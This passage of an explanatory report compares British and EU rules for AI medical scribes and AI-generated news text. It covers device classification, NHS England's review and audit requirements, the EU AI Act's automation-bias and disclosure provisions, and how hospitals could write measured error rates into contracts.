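Earlier British guidance did separate structured from open-ended tasks. PharmiWeb, a pharmaceutical news site, reports that NHS England's April 2025 guidance treated AI scribes as medical devices if they summarised as well as transcribed. This came fairly close to regulating open-ended work more strictly, but the 2026 guidance dropped the distinction.

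The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects to the change because regulators could treat similar products differently depending on how companies market them. Two of the MHRA's own examples support this objection. They have identical functions, and presumably identical error rates, but only the one with the medical claim counts as a device. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports another objection, that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

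The technology trade association techUK defends the decision in *Ambient voice technology regulation*. It argues that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as software that reads medical scans, and that hospitals remain free to buy only scribes with device status. A summary is less risky than an automatic diagnosis if a doctor corrects it, but how much less depends on how many errors the doctor catches. In the children's emergency trial, doctors caught 55% of the errors in AI drafts.

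The position may change again. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*. A national commission on AI in healthcare published its report in September, and Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

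### What NHS England asks of hospitals

Scribes that aren't medical devices still have to meet the health service's own requirements. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It also tells them to audit clinical documents regularly and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They should ask the supplier for evidence of how often the product makes errors and leaves things out.

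That is more specific than a general instruction to keep a human involved, and it names omissions separately. NHS England also lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the risks to reduce. But it doesn't appear to set a maximum error rate or ask hospitals how many errors their clinicians catch. It does give an example uptime figure of 99.9%, but uptime doesn't measure whether a scribe's notes leave out anything important.

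NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health-service leaders issued on the same day as the MHRA's guidance, makes boards responsible for considering automation bias and monitoring risks. It also asks for contracts that let hospitals check performance when the supplier updates its AI model. These checks are useful because an update can change which errors the scribe makes, and a reviewer used to the old errors may not look for new ones.

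### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left most of the silent defects in place despite a warning that the supplied checks were limited.

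The provision doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it shortly before that date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
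| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

The same part of the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. It requires no such figure for the people who check the system, so a provider could report 95% accuracy without anyone knowing how many of the remaining errors reach a patient or job applicant. Tools that summarise news generally fall outside the high-risk categories.

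### AI-written text under editorial responsibility

Article 50 of the act does cover news and has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the rule and its main exception. A publisher doesn't have to label the text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

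*EU AI Act update*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that the exception applies only if the review is substantive, and that a publisher loses the exception if AI makes a material change after sign-off. But IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

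A publisher can therefore meet the condition without knowing how many errors its editors catch. If the Sacramento Bee had published its article in Europe, the reporters' review might well have qualified, even though it missed the mistake. The European Commission describes the label as information about where the text came from, not about whether readers can trust it.

The act also treats earnings stories differently depending on how a publisher produces them, even when the task is the same. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so stories from a traditional template system probably need no label, even if nobody reads them before publication. If a language model wrote the same story from the same table, the story would need a label unless somebody reviewed it. The act also gives publishers no reason to review a model's summaries of earnings calls more closely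 than the earnings stories it writes from tables.

### Error rates in contracts

None of these British or European rules appears to require a measured catch rate, or stricter checks for tasks just because they are open-ended. Buyers can require both in their contracts. A hospital could ask for separate error rates for medication entries, unsupported statements and omissions, and require a new audit whenever the supplier changes the model.

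To show that fewer than 1% of notes contain a serious medication error, auditors would have to check about 300 randomly chosen notes against their recordings and find no such errors, by the rule of three. If they noticed only 60% of these errors, they would need to check 500 notes. If the supplier updated its model every three months, the hospital would have to repeat the audit four times a year. It would need to audit each kind of error it wanted to keep below 1%, but it could check the same notes for several kinds at once.
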